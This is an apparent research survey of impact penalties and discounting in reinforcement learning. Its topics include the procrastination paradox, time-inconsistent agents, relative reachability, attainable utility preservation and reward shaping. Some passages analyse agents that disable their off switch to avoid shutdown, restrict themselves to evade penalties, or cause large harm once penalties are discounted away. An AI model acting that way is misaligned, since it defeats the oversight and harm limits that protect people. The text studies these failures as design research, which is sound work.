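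The same work describes a repeated version of the St. Petersburg game, a series of coin flips with an infinite expected prize. Any prize the agent wins is finite, so a naive agent would give it up after every game and pay a fee to play again. An upper bound on utility prevents this, but it does not help with Hutter's example, where the reward never exceeds 1.

Agent foundations, the theoretical study of how idealised agents should reason, has a version of the problem that involves trust. In it, an endless line of agents, one for each time step, can each press a button. Every agent gets utility 1 if it or any later agent presses. Each agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will. If each agent trusts its successor's proofs, it can prove that a later agent will press, so it doesn't press. All of them reason this way, so none of them ever presses the button.

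This procrastination paradox can arise even when the payoff doesn't grow. Each agent trusts a later one to act, and there is no last agent who must. Similarly, V = 9.9 satisfies the equation V = max(9.9, V) even if nobody ever does the task. A finite line of agents avoids the paradox. Another proposal is to restrict utility so that very late actions can hardly affect it, as discounting does when the payoff is bounded.

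### Agents that keep changing their plans

The agents above could keep to a plan, but a time-inconsistent agent later wants to abandon its plan even though it has learned nothing new. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives a human example. Many people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later they would rather have $100 at once than $110 the next day.

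A planning window that moves forward with the agent can cause endless delay. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that cares equally about the current step and the next one, and about nothing afterwards. It can collect 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At the next step it can collect 2/3 now or 3/4 one step later, so it waits again. This repeats at every step, so the agent never collects anything. An agent with ordinary discounting picks a finite date and keeps to it. They add that such failures seem rare in game-playing programs, even though many of these search to a fixed depth, presumably because most strategic games don't reward this kind of delay.

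Running penalties do reward delay in this way. In the original one-task example, where the change is permanent, an agent that looks N steps ahead without discounting gets 10 − 0.1N if it acts now. If it acts at the last step of the window, it gets 9.9, because the later penalties fall outside the window. With N = 10, acting now returns only 9.0, so the agent plans to act nine steps from now. One step later the window has moved, and the best time to act is again nine steps away. The agent therefore never acts at any N above 1, even when the horizon is far too short for the running penalty to outweigh the reward.

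Discounting within the window solves this. If the agent also applies a factor γ, acting now beats acting k steps later, for any k inside the window, by

(1 − γᵏ) · (10 − 0.1/(1−γ))

This is positive for any window length if γ is below 0.99. A strict cut-off is therefore a poor substitute for ordinary discounting when a task stays available.

Economists call an agent naive if it assumes that its future selves will carry out its current plan. *Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) gives the example of a smoker who can either go through the hardship of quitting at some point before death or never quit and die painfully. The best time to quit depends on when the smoker makes the plan, and a naive smoker keeps making new plans and never quits. A sophisticated agent predicts how its preferences will change and looks for a strategy that none of its future selves will want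 to abandon.

Lattimore and Hutter model this as a game with one player for each time step and prove that an equilibrium always exists under their assumptions. Their two-step example has two equilibria. The agent is willing to act at odd steps in one and at even steps in the other. Either way, it collects a reward by the second step.

By the same reasoning, the agent with a moving window does the task in the one-task example, but only if N is below 100. With N = 10, a player waits if it expects one of the next nine players to act. Otherwise it acts, since a return of 9.0 is better than nothing. The task is therefore done within the first ten steps. With N above 100, acting now returns less than 0, so no player acts.

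Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues (2016), in *Doing It Now, Later, or Never*, study similar games in which an infinite sequence of players choose whether to stop or pass the decision on. They show that both naive and sophisticated solutions exist for any positive tolerance ε, however small. A tolerance also gives Hutter's agent a reason to stop, since it can act in cycle 100 if it accepts a reward within 0.01 of the unattainable 1.

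### Discounting harm faster than reward

Separate discount factors for reward and penalty can also cause endless delay. Suppose an action brings a reward of 10, which the agent discounts at 0.99, and a one-off penalty of 12, which it discounts at 0.9. Acting k steps from now is worth

10 · 0.99ᵏ − 12 · 0.9ᵏ

| Steps until the agent acts | Discounted reward | Discounted penalty | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
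| 0 | 10 | 12 | −2 |
| 1 | 9.9 | 10.8 | −0.9 |
| 2 | 9.80 | 9.72 | +0.08 |
| 27 | 7.62 | 0.70 | +6.93 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 0.0003 | +3.66 |

The best plan is to act 27 steps from now. An agent that sticks to this plan acts at step 27, but one that replans at every step always finds that the best time is still 27 steps away, so it never acts.

Predicting its own delays doesn't help this agent. Acting now is worth −2, which is worse than acting at any later step or never acting, so no future self will be willing to act. The agent would need a way to commit itself in advance, and a device that forced it to act at step 27 would be worth 6.93 to it.

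This agent's penalty is larger than its reward, which could justify never acting, but the delay also occurs when acting now has a positive value. With a penalty of 5, acting now is worth +5, but acting 17 steps from now is worth about +7.60, so a naive agent still waits for ever. Waiting one step reduces the discounted reward by 0.1 and the discounted penalty by a tenth, so any penalty above 1 is enough to make the agent wait. With a penalty of 5, a sophisticated agent acts within 69 steps, because waiting longer would be worth less than acting now.

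Whether the agent benefits from waiting depends on which of the two discount factors is larger. If it discounts harm more slowly than reward, as in the earlier stream of tasks, waiting increases the penalty relative to the reward, so the agent has no reason to wait.

### Why the weights have to depend on history

Each of the two discount factors would give consistent plans if it applied to both reward and penalty. The proof of Pitis's theorem shows why combining them can make plans inconsistent. Under the theorem's assumptions, a result by the economist John Harsanyi implies that the combined value is a weighted sum of the objectives' values, with the same weights in every state. Consistency over time also requires the combined value to equal the current reward plus a discount factor times the combined value of what follows.

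Take two plans with equal penalties but different rewards. Postponing both by one step multiplies the difference between their values by 0.99, so the combined discount factor must be 0.99. If two plans have equal rewards but different penalties, then by the same argument the factor must be 0.9. No single factor can be both, and changing the fixed weights on reward and penalty doesn't help, because the weights cancel out.

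The record of the past that restores consistency is a set of changing weights, one for each objective. After each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. In the 27-step example, the penalty's weight relative to the reward's falls by a factor of 1.1 at each step. At step 27, the penalty of 12 counts as about 0.92 against the reward of 10, and the agent acts. The same action in the same state is worth −2 at step 0 and about +9.1 at step 27.

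This method fixes only the ratios between the weights and leaves the combined discount factor open. One could use the largest individual factor or rescale the weights to add up to 1. Pitis treats how to choose as an unanswered ethical question and warns against accepting an answer merely because it seems to work.

Consistency also creates a safety problem. By step 100, the penalty's relative weight has fallen to about 1/13,800. If the agent can then earn a reward of 10 by causing a harm with a penalty of 100,000, it will do so, because the penalty counts as only about 7.3. The agent is still following the preferences it had at step 0, when harm 100 steps away seemed negligible. Economists call this a first-period dictatorship, because the preferences at the first step decide every later choice.

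Pitis proposes two compromises. In N-step commitment, the agent keeps to its plan for N steps and then resets the weights. If the agent in the 27-step example ignores the coming reset when it plans, N must be at least 28 for it to act. In "historical discounting", each update mixes the carried-over weights with the original ones, in the proportions η and 1−η. Pitis tests this in a version of the work-and-play example where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play. Measured by the agent's preferences at the first step, the resulting behaviour is worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 at η = 0.98, and 2.635 at η = 0, when the agent gives its past preferences no weight.

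Historical discounting can also solve the 27-step example without removing all protection. With a combined discount factor of 0.99, the agent acts once the penalty's relative weight has fallen to 1/12. This never happens at η = 0.99, where the weight settles at 0.1, but it eventually happens at η = 0.992, where the weight settles at about 0.081. At that weight, a penalty of 100,000 would still count as more than 8,000, which is enough to stop the agent from causing the harm. However, the range of suitable η is narrow and depends on the reward and penalty.

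### A horizon that grows with age

Discounting can be consistent without being exponential. Lattimore and Hutter let the weights depend on the agent's age. Write d(k, t) for the weight that an agent of age k puts on a reward at time t. They prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment exactly when, for each age k, there is a number αₖ such that

d(k, t) = αₖ · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards

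To keep to its plans, the agent must attach its weights to fixed dates and may only rescale all of them together as it ages. Suppose two rewards arrive at different dates and are sized so that the agent is indifferent between them at age 1. If the ratio of the two weights has changed by age k, the agent then prefers one of the rewards. If the other reward were slightly larger, the agent would plan at age 1 to choose it and abandon that plan by age k.

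If the weights depend only on how far away a reward is, ordinary exponential discounting is the only consistent scheme. This result goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. A moving window is inconsistent, unlike a fixed end date. Small departures from consistency cause little loss, because the loss from future changes of plan is at most roughly the sum of the changes in the weights. Rounding errors in γ, for example, cannot cause the worst kinds of delay.

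Hutter is particularly interested in weights such as 1/(t(t+1)), where t counts steps from 1. The weights from step t onwards sum to 1/t, which is t+1 times the weight of step t itself. The agent's horizon therefore grows in proportion to its age. Hutter finds this appealing because the designer doesn't have to choose a time scale in advance, and because people of age k seldom seem to plan more than about k years ahead.

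In the one-task example, this agent becomes less willing to act as it gets older. Relative to the weight of the current step, doing the task at step t is worth

10 − 0.1(t+1)

This is positive up to step 98, zero at step 99 and negative from then on. An agent that gets the task at step 1 does it immediately. If a new task of the same kind arrives at every step, the agent does the first 98, may do the 99th and then does nothing for ever. It planned this from the start, so its inaction isn't the result of delay or a change of mind.

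Other schemes can be compared by asking how many current steps a permanent penalty counts for.

| Weight on step t | A permanent penalty counts for | When the agent accepts the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9ᵗ | 10 steps | Always |
| 0.999ᵗ | 1,000 steps | Never |
| 1/(t(t+1)) | t+1 steps | Before step 99 |
| 1/t¹·¹ | About 10t steps | Before about step 10 |
| 1/t³ | About t/2 steps | Before about step 200 |
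| 1 up to step 1,000, then 0 | 1,001−t steps | After step 901 |

Lowering λ only delays the point at which the agent starts refusing the task. At λ = 0.01, with weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent refuses from step 1,000 onwards. Under any scheme whose horizon grows without limit, the agent eventually refuses every task that leaves a permanent running penalty.

Dividing the value of acting by t+1 gives 10/(t+1) − 0.1, which is the average reward from doing the task over t+1 undiscounted steps. As the agent ages, its judgement therefore approaches that of the average criterion. Hutter proves more generally that, for any bounded stream of rewards, the long-run average equals the limit of the normalised future discounted value whenever both exist. Dewanto and Gallagher leave such schemes out of their survey because these schemes lack the expansion into gain, bias and higher-order terms that ordinary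 discounting allows.

### Penalties that make an agent restrict itself

A penalty can make an agent time-inconsistent even with a single, constant discount factor. *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (Armstrong, 2020) follows up an earlier demonstration that an agent may accept a loss to restrict its own future choices and so avoid a penalty.

In the demonstration, a robot on a grid gets a reward the first time it stands on a blue button. The designer uses attainable utility preservation with reaching a red button as the auxiliary goal, so the robot incurs a penalty whenever a move changes how soon it could reach the red button. The robot starts 8 steps from the blue button and 7 from the red one. The direct route to the blue button passes within 3 steps of the red button and ends 7 steps from it.

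Suppose that the reward is 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalties add up with a weight of 1. The direct route earns 0.9⁸, or 0.43, and its penalties add up to 2(0.9³ − 0.9⁷), or 0.50. The total is −0.07, so the robot does better by staying where it is. A 46-step detour that keeps further from the red button is even worse, at about −0.86.

Now suppose that the robot can, without losing any reward, block itself from moving south for a while, so that the earliest it could reach the red button is 15 steps away instead of 7. It incurs a single penalty of 0.9⁷ − 0.9¹⁵, or 0.27. It can then walk straight to the blue button without further penalty, because its position no longer affects how soon it could reach the red one. The total is +0.16. By giving up an option it never intended to use, the robot avoids the penalty for walking to the blue button, which would otherwise have kept it inactive.

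Armstrong finds that the problem arises because the penalty depends on what the agent could achieve with its best available actions, so removing some of those actions changes the penalty. The stepwise inaction baseline, which resets at every step, is not the cause. If the penalty depends only on the environment and on the current and previous states, it is an ordinary reward function, and the agent has no reason to restrict itself. The running penalty in the one-task example is of this kind, because d is fixed for each state.

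Armstrong calls such an agent only "kinda" time-consistent. A designer can describe the blocked robot as having fewer actions, or as being in a new state where moving south has no effect. Under the second description, the penalty depends only on states and the agent is formally consistent, but it still has the same reason to enter the state where it cannot go south. A commenter on the post suggested that an external system could calculate the penalty as if the agent had never restricted itself. In this example, that would remove the incentive and the robot would go back to doing nothing, provided the system could recognise every way an agent might limit its own abilities.

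## Can a penalty charge for a change once instead of at every step?

A designer could remove the mismatch between a one-off reward and a running penalty by making the penalty one-off too. Several methods are meant to do this. Each has to keep the total penalty for a harmless change bounded as γ approaches 1, while still deterring real harm.

### Comparing each action with doing nothing

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with a no-op at the same step. With this baseline, doing the task in the one-task example gives d = 1 and a penalty of 0.1. After that, the world stays changed whatever the agent does, so d = 0. Doing the task therefore returns 9.9 at every γ, and there is no longer an inaction threshold.

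The designer no longer has to adjust the penalty weight λ to the horizon either. Suppose a harmful change has d = 50 and also gives a reward of 10. With a running penalty, the agent does the harmless task and refuses the harmful one only if λ is between 0.2(1−γ) and 10(1−γ). With the stepwise baseline, the range is 0.2 to 10 for every γ.

The baseline also removes the incentive for offsetting, where an agent undoes its finished work, because putting a rescued vase back on the conveyor belt does not reduce the agent's penalty.

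In its simplest form, however, the stepwise baseline misses delayed harm. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole at the next step. By the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it, so the baseline includes the broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with inaction rollouts. They simulate the no-op from both the current state and the baseline state, compare the two futures step by step, and give the difference k steps ahead the weight (1−γ)γᵏ. These weights add up to 1, so the penalty for a change that starts immediately and lasts forever equals the size of the change. If the change starts τ steps later, the penalty is γ^τ times its size.

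A one-time penalty can deter delayed harm and still allow harmless tasks. If the tank leaks 1,000 steps after the agent fills it, with a measured harm of 10,000 and λ = 0.1, the penalty for filling it is about 368 at γ = 0.999. The agent therefore won't fill the tank for a reward of 10, but it still does the harmless task, for a return of 9.9. With a running penalty, no single γ gave both results at that delay. However, the agent needs a model that can predict the leak 1,000 steps ahead. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at only one later step, which is simpler but misses any harm that appears after it.

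The rollout weights also make the penalty for temporary harm small. An effect that starts immediately and disappears by itself after n steps receives a penalty of 1−γⁿ times its size. For an effect that lasts 100 steps, the penalty is 63 per cent of its size at γ = 0.99 and under 10 per cent at γ = 0.999.

### When undoing an action is the right thing to do

An agent with the stepwise baseline has no reason to prevent delayed harm that it has already set in motion. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues (2020), an agent must open the front door to go to the store, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts this, so the agent incurs the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

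Vika (2020) gives a more serious case in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*. A car has to accelerate to reach its destination, then keeps its speed unless the agent brakes. Further along the road are a red light and a pedestrian. When the agent accelerates, it incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian. At the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome and adds no further penalty, while braking departs from the default and would probably incur a second penalty.

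Whether an agent should offset an effect therefore depends on whether the effect is part of the task. It should close the door but not put the rescued vase back on the belt. Vika proposes returning to the inaction baseline and rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, but this approach has the drawbacks that Lindner and colleagues describe. If task rewards are rare, another option is to restart the inaction baseline each time the agent receives a reward. The agent then has a reason to close the door before it reaches the store, but no reason to put the vase back after it receives its reward.

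With restarts, the total penalty depends on how long the agent waits for its reward rather than on the horizon. In the one-task example, the reward comes with the change, so the penalty stops at once. If the reward came more than 100 steps after the change, the undiscounted penalties would exceed 10 before the restart, and the agent would do nothing.

### Tasks that take many actions

The stepwise baseline limits the penalty for one action, but a task may need many actions. Suppose a robot needs 200 shovelfuls to dig a tunnel, each shovelful makes a permanent change with d = 1, and the robot receives a reward of 10 at the end. At λ = 0.1 the penalties add up to 20 before discounting, so the robot never starts. If the work and the reward both continue for ever, they have the same timing, so the horizon doesn't matter.

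A penalty can still recur at every step when an action's effects vanish as soon as the agent stops. If the agent has to hold a spring-loaded door open, comparing single states gives d = 1 at every step of holding, which is a running penalty again. With weighted rollouts, each step of holding makes the door swing shut one step later in the simulated future, so the penalty per step is only λ(1−γ). The total penalty for holding the door open for ever is then λ.

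The number of actions also depends on how finely the designer divides time. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Turner argues that finer action steps can raise the total penalty but never lower it. Suppose that one action lowers the agent's ability to pursue some goal from 0.8 to 0.6, for a penalty of 0.2. If the designer splits this into two actions, and the first raises the ability to 0.9 before the second lowers it to 0.6, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.3, for a total of 0.4. By the triangle inequality, the penalties for the smaller steps always add up to at least the penalty for the single action. The small reference action that sets the agent's allowance remains a single action, so the allowance doesn't grow with the total penalty.

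Turner offers this as reassurance that the penalty is not too lenient. It also means that shortening a robot's control steps may make a harmless plan exceed its penalty allowance, whatever the value of γ.

Rollouts can also affect the timing of a plan. In one of Turner's grid worlds, the agent must cross the path of a dog without running it over. The rollout after each action assumes that the agent then stops, and stopping halfway would leave it in the dog's way. The agent waited until near the end of its plan, when it could enter the path without incurring a penalty for this.

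### Relative reachability

So far d has been a given number. Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues propose, calculates it in four steps:

1. For every state s, find how many steps N the agent needs to reach s from the current state, and score its reachability as γᵣᴺ, or 0 if the agent can't reach it. The reachability discount γᵣ is separate from the agent's own γ.
2. Do the same from the baseline state.
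3. For each s, take the amount by which reachability from the current state falls short, and count any gain as 0.
4. Average these shortfalls over all states.

With γᵣ = 1 only irreversible changes count. With γᵣ = 0.99 the agent also incurs a penalty for making states harder to reach.

The average can never exceed 1, which keeps each penalty bounded but means that further harm can add very little to it. With ten vases, each whole or broken, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. If γᵣ = 1, breaking the first vase makes half of all states unreachable and adds 0.5 to the penalty. Breaking the second makes half of the remaining states unreachable and adds 0.25, and breaking the tenth adds about 0.001. Suppose λ is 1, γ is close to 1 and the agent gains 0.2 from each vase it breaks. Breaking only one vase leaves the agent 0.3 worse off, but breaking all ten gains 2 and incurs a total penalty of just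 under 1, so the agent does better to break every vase than to break none.

The stepwise baseline helps a little with the simpler unreachability measure, because the baseline is updated as the world changes, so breaking a second vase later incurs a new penalty. But breaking a hundred vases in one action incurs no larger penalty than breaking one.

Krakovna and colleagues tested combinations of baseline and measure on small grid worlds. Their agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes, and the results are averages over 20 runs. Scores are scaled so that 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired behaviour.

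| Environment | Starting-state baseline | Inaction baseline | Stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on a conveyor belt | Relative reachability takes the sushi off the belt | No interference | No interference |
| Vase on a conveyor belt | Vase saved | Most versions put the vase back | Vase saved |
| Box in the way | Relative reachability avoids the corner, unreachability doesn't | Same | Same |

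In the vase environment, both measures scored 0 with the inaction baseline and γᵣ = 0.99. With γᵣ = 1 and gains counted as 0, they avoided offsetting. Taking the vase off the belt is reversible, so those versions never penalised it and there was nothing to offset. Krakovna and colleagues tuned the weight for each penalty and environment, so the experiments compare incentives at a well-chosen weight and do not test whether that weight still works over a longer horizon.

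### Attainable utility preservation

Attainable utility preservation replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the discounted reward it could collect towards that goal if it took action a now and then pursued the goal as well as possible. The penalised reward is

R(s, a) − λ · [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, no-op)]

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's ability to pursue each goal, counting gains and losses alike. The denominator is the agent's total ability to pursue those goals after a no-op, so the ratio doesn't depend on the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

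Dividing in this way also changes how the penalty responds to the horizon. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to sit in a certain corner, which gives a reward of 1 per step. A step away from the corner delays arrival by one step compared with a no-op, so it lowers Q by a fraction 1−γ, which is 0.5 at γ = 0.5, 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.004 at γ = 0.996. An action that permanently halves the reward available in the corner lowers Q by half at every γ. A longer horizon therefore reduces the penalty for ordinary movement and leaves the penalty for lasting damage unchanged, which is the opposite of the trend in the one-task example.

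Turner and colleagues use a shutdown example to show why this method also needs rollouts. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and the agent will be shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. If it disables the switch at the first step, its attainable reward is 1/(1−γ). If it takes the no-op, it can still disable the switch at the second step, and they put its attainable reward at γ/(1−γ). The difference is only 1. If a rollout continues the no-op until shutdown, the difference is 1/(1−γ), because the agent can get no reward once it is off.

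At γ = 0.996, the difference is 1 without the rollout and 250 with it. Dividing each by the agent's ability after a no-op, which is 249, gives about 0.004 and 1.004. At the default λ of 0.67, the penalty for disabling the switch is then about 0.003 without the rollout and 0.67 with it. Reaching the goal is worth 0.33 after its own penalty, so the agent disables the switch only without the rollout. A longer horizon makes the penalty without the rollout even smaller.

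Their main experiments used γ = 0.996, λ = 0.67 and 30 randomly generated auxiliary rewards. The agents explored at random for 4,000 episodes, then mostly followed what they had learned for another 2,000. An agent scored 1 for completing the task and lost 2 for causing the side effect, but it never observed this loss. Each of the five tests had a different side effect to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the off switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person.

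| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Attainable utility preservation with rollouts | None |
| Same method without a model or rollouts | Off switch |
| Same method with the starting-state baseline | Off switch, pallet |
| Same method with the inaction baseline | Vase |
| Same method, counting only losses of ability | Off switch |
| Relative reachability with the inaction baseline | Off switch, vase |
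| No penalty | Crate, person, off switch |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains as well as losses. A penalty that counts only losses fails the off-switch test because staying on increases what the agent can do, which the penalty ignores. Krakovna and colleagues found the same pattern with the inaction baseline, but warn that penalising gains may also hinder desirable changes.

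The version without a model did best in the crate test at about γ = 0.996 and worse as γ came closer to 1. Turner and colleagues attribute this decline to sample complexity, because with a longer horizon the agent needs more experience to learn its auxiliary Q-values accurately. On that explanation, the decline only resembles the inaction threshold. Low values of γ also worsened performance, because every movement was then heavily penalised, as in the corner example. As few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough for good behaviour in the crate test.

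*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a work on training networks to care for others, observes that attainable utility preservation and the future-task method both protect the agent's own options. If a person lost something valuable that had little effect on what the agent could reach, the penalty would be small at any horizon.

### Penalising the difference between two states

Another way to charge once is to penalise changes in a measure and not its level. Let Φ be the measured deviation of a state, 0 in the untouched state and 1 in the changed state. Reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to help an agent learn faster, has a well-known formula of this type:

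γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

This formula has no effect as a penalty. With λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, doing the task in the one-task example incurs a penalty of 0.099. At every later step the penalty is 0.1 × (0.99 − 1) = −0.001, and the discounted sum of these later penalties is −0.099. The total is zero, and it would still be zero if the change were a catastrophe with Φ = 1,000,000.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that adding such a term never changes which policies are optimal. The proof is short, and *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) sets it out. When the terms for successive steps are added with their discount weights, each intermediate Φ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps, this leaves only

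γᵀΦ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the first part vanishes as T grows. The second part doesn't depend on the policy. An agent also can't gain by repeating a loop. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that single steps of a loop may carry positive shaping rewards, but their discounted sum reduces to the same constant.

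According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, adding a term that is not potential-based can change the optimal policy in some environment, unless the term only rescales the reward. A penalty meant to change what the agent does therefore cannot be potential-based.

One departure is to let the task end. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that Φ must be 0 in every final state for shaping to be guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. If a designer instead sets Φ to the true deviation in the final state, the agent is penalised by γᵀΦ for the state of the world when the task ends.

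A second departure is to drop the factor γ and charge Φ(next state) − Φ(current state). Write S for the discounted total of Φ over the states that the agent's actions lead to. The first terms of the penalty then add up to S and the second terms to Φ(first state) + γS, so the whole penalty is

(1−γ)S − Φ(first state)

For a permanent change of size 1, S is 1/(1−γ) and the penalty is 1 at every γ. The one-task example then has a return of 9.9 at λ = 0.1, as with the stepwise baseline. But if the agent undoes the change n steps later, the penalty is partly reversed, leaving only 1−γⁿ times the size of the change. The table gives the penalty for a harmful change of size 50 at λ = 1.

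| Duration of the harm | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 32.6 | 4.8 | 0.5 |
| 100 steps | 50.0 | 31.7 | 4.8 |
| Permanent | 50 | 50 | 50 |

An agent offered a reward of 10 for cutting off somebody's water for 100 steps refuses at γ = 0.99 and accepts at γ = 0.999. The penalty for harm of any fixed duration approaches zero as γ approaches 1, even if the harm is severe for the people affected.

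The refund also brings back offsetting, because the agent can recover part of the penalty by undoing useful work. A designer could instead penalise only increases in Φ, without refunding decreases. The agent would then receive the full penalty for temporary harm, but it would lose the incentive to repair what it had broken. *Towards a New Impact Measure* makes a similar choice by adding up absolute changes, so that no later action can reduce a penalty already incurred.

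### Multiplying the weight by 1−γ

Another option, which may seem simpler, is to keep the running penalty and multiply λ by 1−γ. The penalty for the harmless change in the one-task example is then 0.1 × (1−γ) per step, which gives a discounted total of 0.1 at every γ.

For running penalties, this is the difference penalty in another form. The total is (1−γ)S, and subtracting Φ(first state) lowers every policy's penalty by the same amount, so both designs rank policies identically. Under both, the penalty for temporary harm approaches zero as γ approaches 1.

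Multiplying every penalty by 1−γ also shrinks one-off penalties. The penalty of 50 for the serious accident would fall to 5 at γ = 0.9, 0.5 at γ = 0.99 and 0.05 at γ = 0.999, so the agent would cause the accident for a reward of 10 at all three values. The designer could scale only the penalties that recur at every step, but would need to know in advance which harms will last.

A recurring reward creates a further problem. Suppose a disaster gives the agent a reward of 0.2 and a penalty of 5 at every step. Without scaling, the net reward is −4.8 per step, so the agent refuses at every γ. With scaling, the penalty totals 5, while the rewards add up to 2 at γ = 0.9, 20 at γ = 0.99 and 200 at γ = 0.999. The agent therefore accepts the disaster once γ exceeds 0.96. The stepwise baseline has the same weakness, because it penalises the disaster only once while the reward continues.

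The factor 1−γ also appears when a designer judges a whole plan at one random moment. In a comment on the post about baselines, Vika suggests choosing a random number N, simulating N steps of the agent's policy and N steps of inaction, and comparing the two final states. If the designer draws N with probability (1−γ)γᴺ, the expected penalty is (1−γ) times the discounted sum of the deviations. Unlike the stepwise baseline, this method gives the agent credit for planning to close the door. But the agent needs a complete model of the environment, whereas inaction rollouts need only predictions of what happens after a no-op.

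### Judging the world when the task ends

Krakovna and colleagues take the idea of a single judgement further in their 2020 paper, where they reward the agent for still being able to do an unknown future task. The reward at each step is

β · D · (average value of the possible future tasks)

where β is the weight. D is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1−γ at every other step. The value of a future task is γᴺ if the agent would need N steps to reach that task's goal, and 0 if it can't.

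Whenever the task ends, the discounted weights on all steps add up to exactly 1:

(1−γ)(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻¹) + γᵀ = 1

The future-task reward therefore lies between 0 and β, so a permanent change can lower it by at most β. The agent also loses nothing by finishing, because ending the task in a given state earns it as much as staying there for ever. Under attainable utility preservation, by contrast, ending the episode reduces every auxiliary value to zero.

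If the task is short compared with the horizon, most of the weight falls on the final state. For a task that ends at step 20, that state carries 82 per cent of the weight at γ = 0.99 and 98 per cent at γ = 0.999. Damage that lasts from step 5 to step 15 carries 9 per cent and 1 per cent respectively, so damage that the agent repairs before it finishes adds little to the penalty. Delays also matter less at long horizons. A change that delays a goal by 100 steps multiplies the goal's value by 0.37 at γ = 0.99 but by 0.90 at γ = 0.999.

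In its basic form, this reward gives the agent a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a world that moves by default from state 0 to state 1 and can't return. The agent can block the move, which keeps both states reachable. It gains from blocking whenever the chance that the future task needs state 0 is more than 1−γ times the chance that it needs state 1. At γ = 0.99, the agent would let the world move only if a task needing state 1 were at least 100 times as likely as a task needing state 0.

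To remove this incentive, they simulate a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning. The first agent receives the reward for a future task only once both agents have reached its goal, so options that would have disappeared anyway no longer count. In a deterministic environment, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability, and they prove that following the baseline policy maximises the future-task reward. Acting therefore never does better than doing nothing on side effects, but it can lose at most β. If the task reward is larger than β and received immediately, the task is worth doing at every horizon.

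They try eight values of β between 0.3 and 1,000 and choose the highest at which the agent still earns the full task reward. This rules out permanent inaction in the environment used for tuning. It also means that if a task can only be done by causing harm, the designer lowers β until the agent does it.

The experiments compared this method with a reward for reversibility, which depends only on the agent's ability to return to the start. The table gives the average number of interferences or side effects per episode. The last two environments are puzzles in which the agent collects coins and can get boxes permanently stuck.

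| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two boxes | Three boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not feasible |
| Future tasks, neural network, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

With three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory, but a small neural network that estimated the values avoided about two thirds of the side effects. The exact agents used γ = 0.99 and the network agents used γ = 0.95, so these results do not show how the method behaves when γ is closer to 1.

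### How recent work sets the weight

A one-off penalty still needs a weight, which recent methods choose in different ways. Few of these methods still train agents in grid worlds. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that research on agents built from language models has mostly examined side effects in evaluation, after training. Among methods that use penalties in training, *RLVP* recommends penalising the agent for what it does but never for what it fails to do, and pairing each penalty with a credit for fulfilling the corresponding requirement.

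Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set the weight β by hand. At each step they subtract β times a harm rate, the probability that a patient's outcome at that step is worse than it would have been under a reference treatment. They tried three weights on data from 8,916 synthetic HIV patients, measured monthly for 60 months. Ignoring harm gave an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.27. In one of their settings, a weight of 3 lowered the average outcome to 5.32 and the harm rate to 0.12, and a weight of 7 lowered them to 5.10 and 0.07.

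The penalty and the benefit of treatment both recur, so the horizon doesn't affect the choice for a patient whose condition stays the same. With a large enough β, the policy always gives the reference treatment. The harm rate compares only outcomes at the current step, so it leaves out side effects that appear months later.

The penalty whose weight Overman and Bayati adjust during deployment adapts attainable utility preservation, with scores from several overseers in place of the auxiliary Q-values. It compares each action with a baseline action in the same state, so it charges per action, like the stepwise baseline. After each step the weight changes by

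η · (loss − α)

where the loss is between 0 and 1, α is the rate of harm that the designer accepts, and η is the step size. With η = 0.1 and α = 0.1, a harmful step with a loss of 1 raises the weight by 0.09 and each safe step lowers it by 0.01, so nine safe steps cancel one harmful step.

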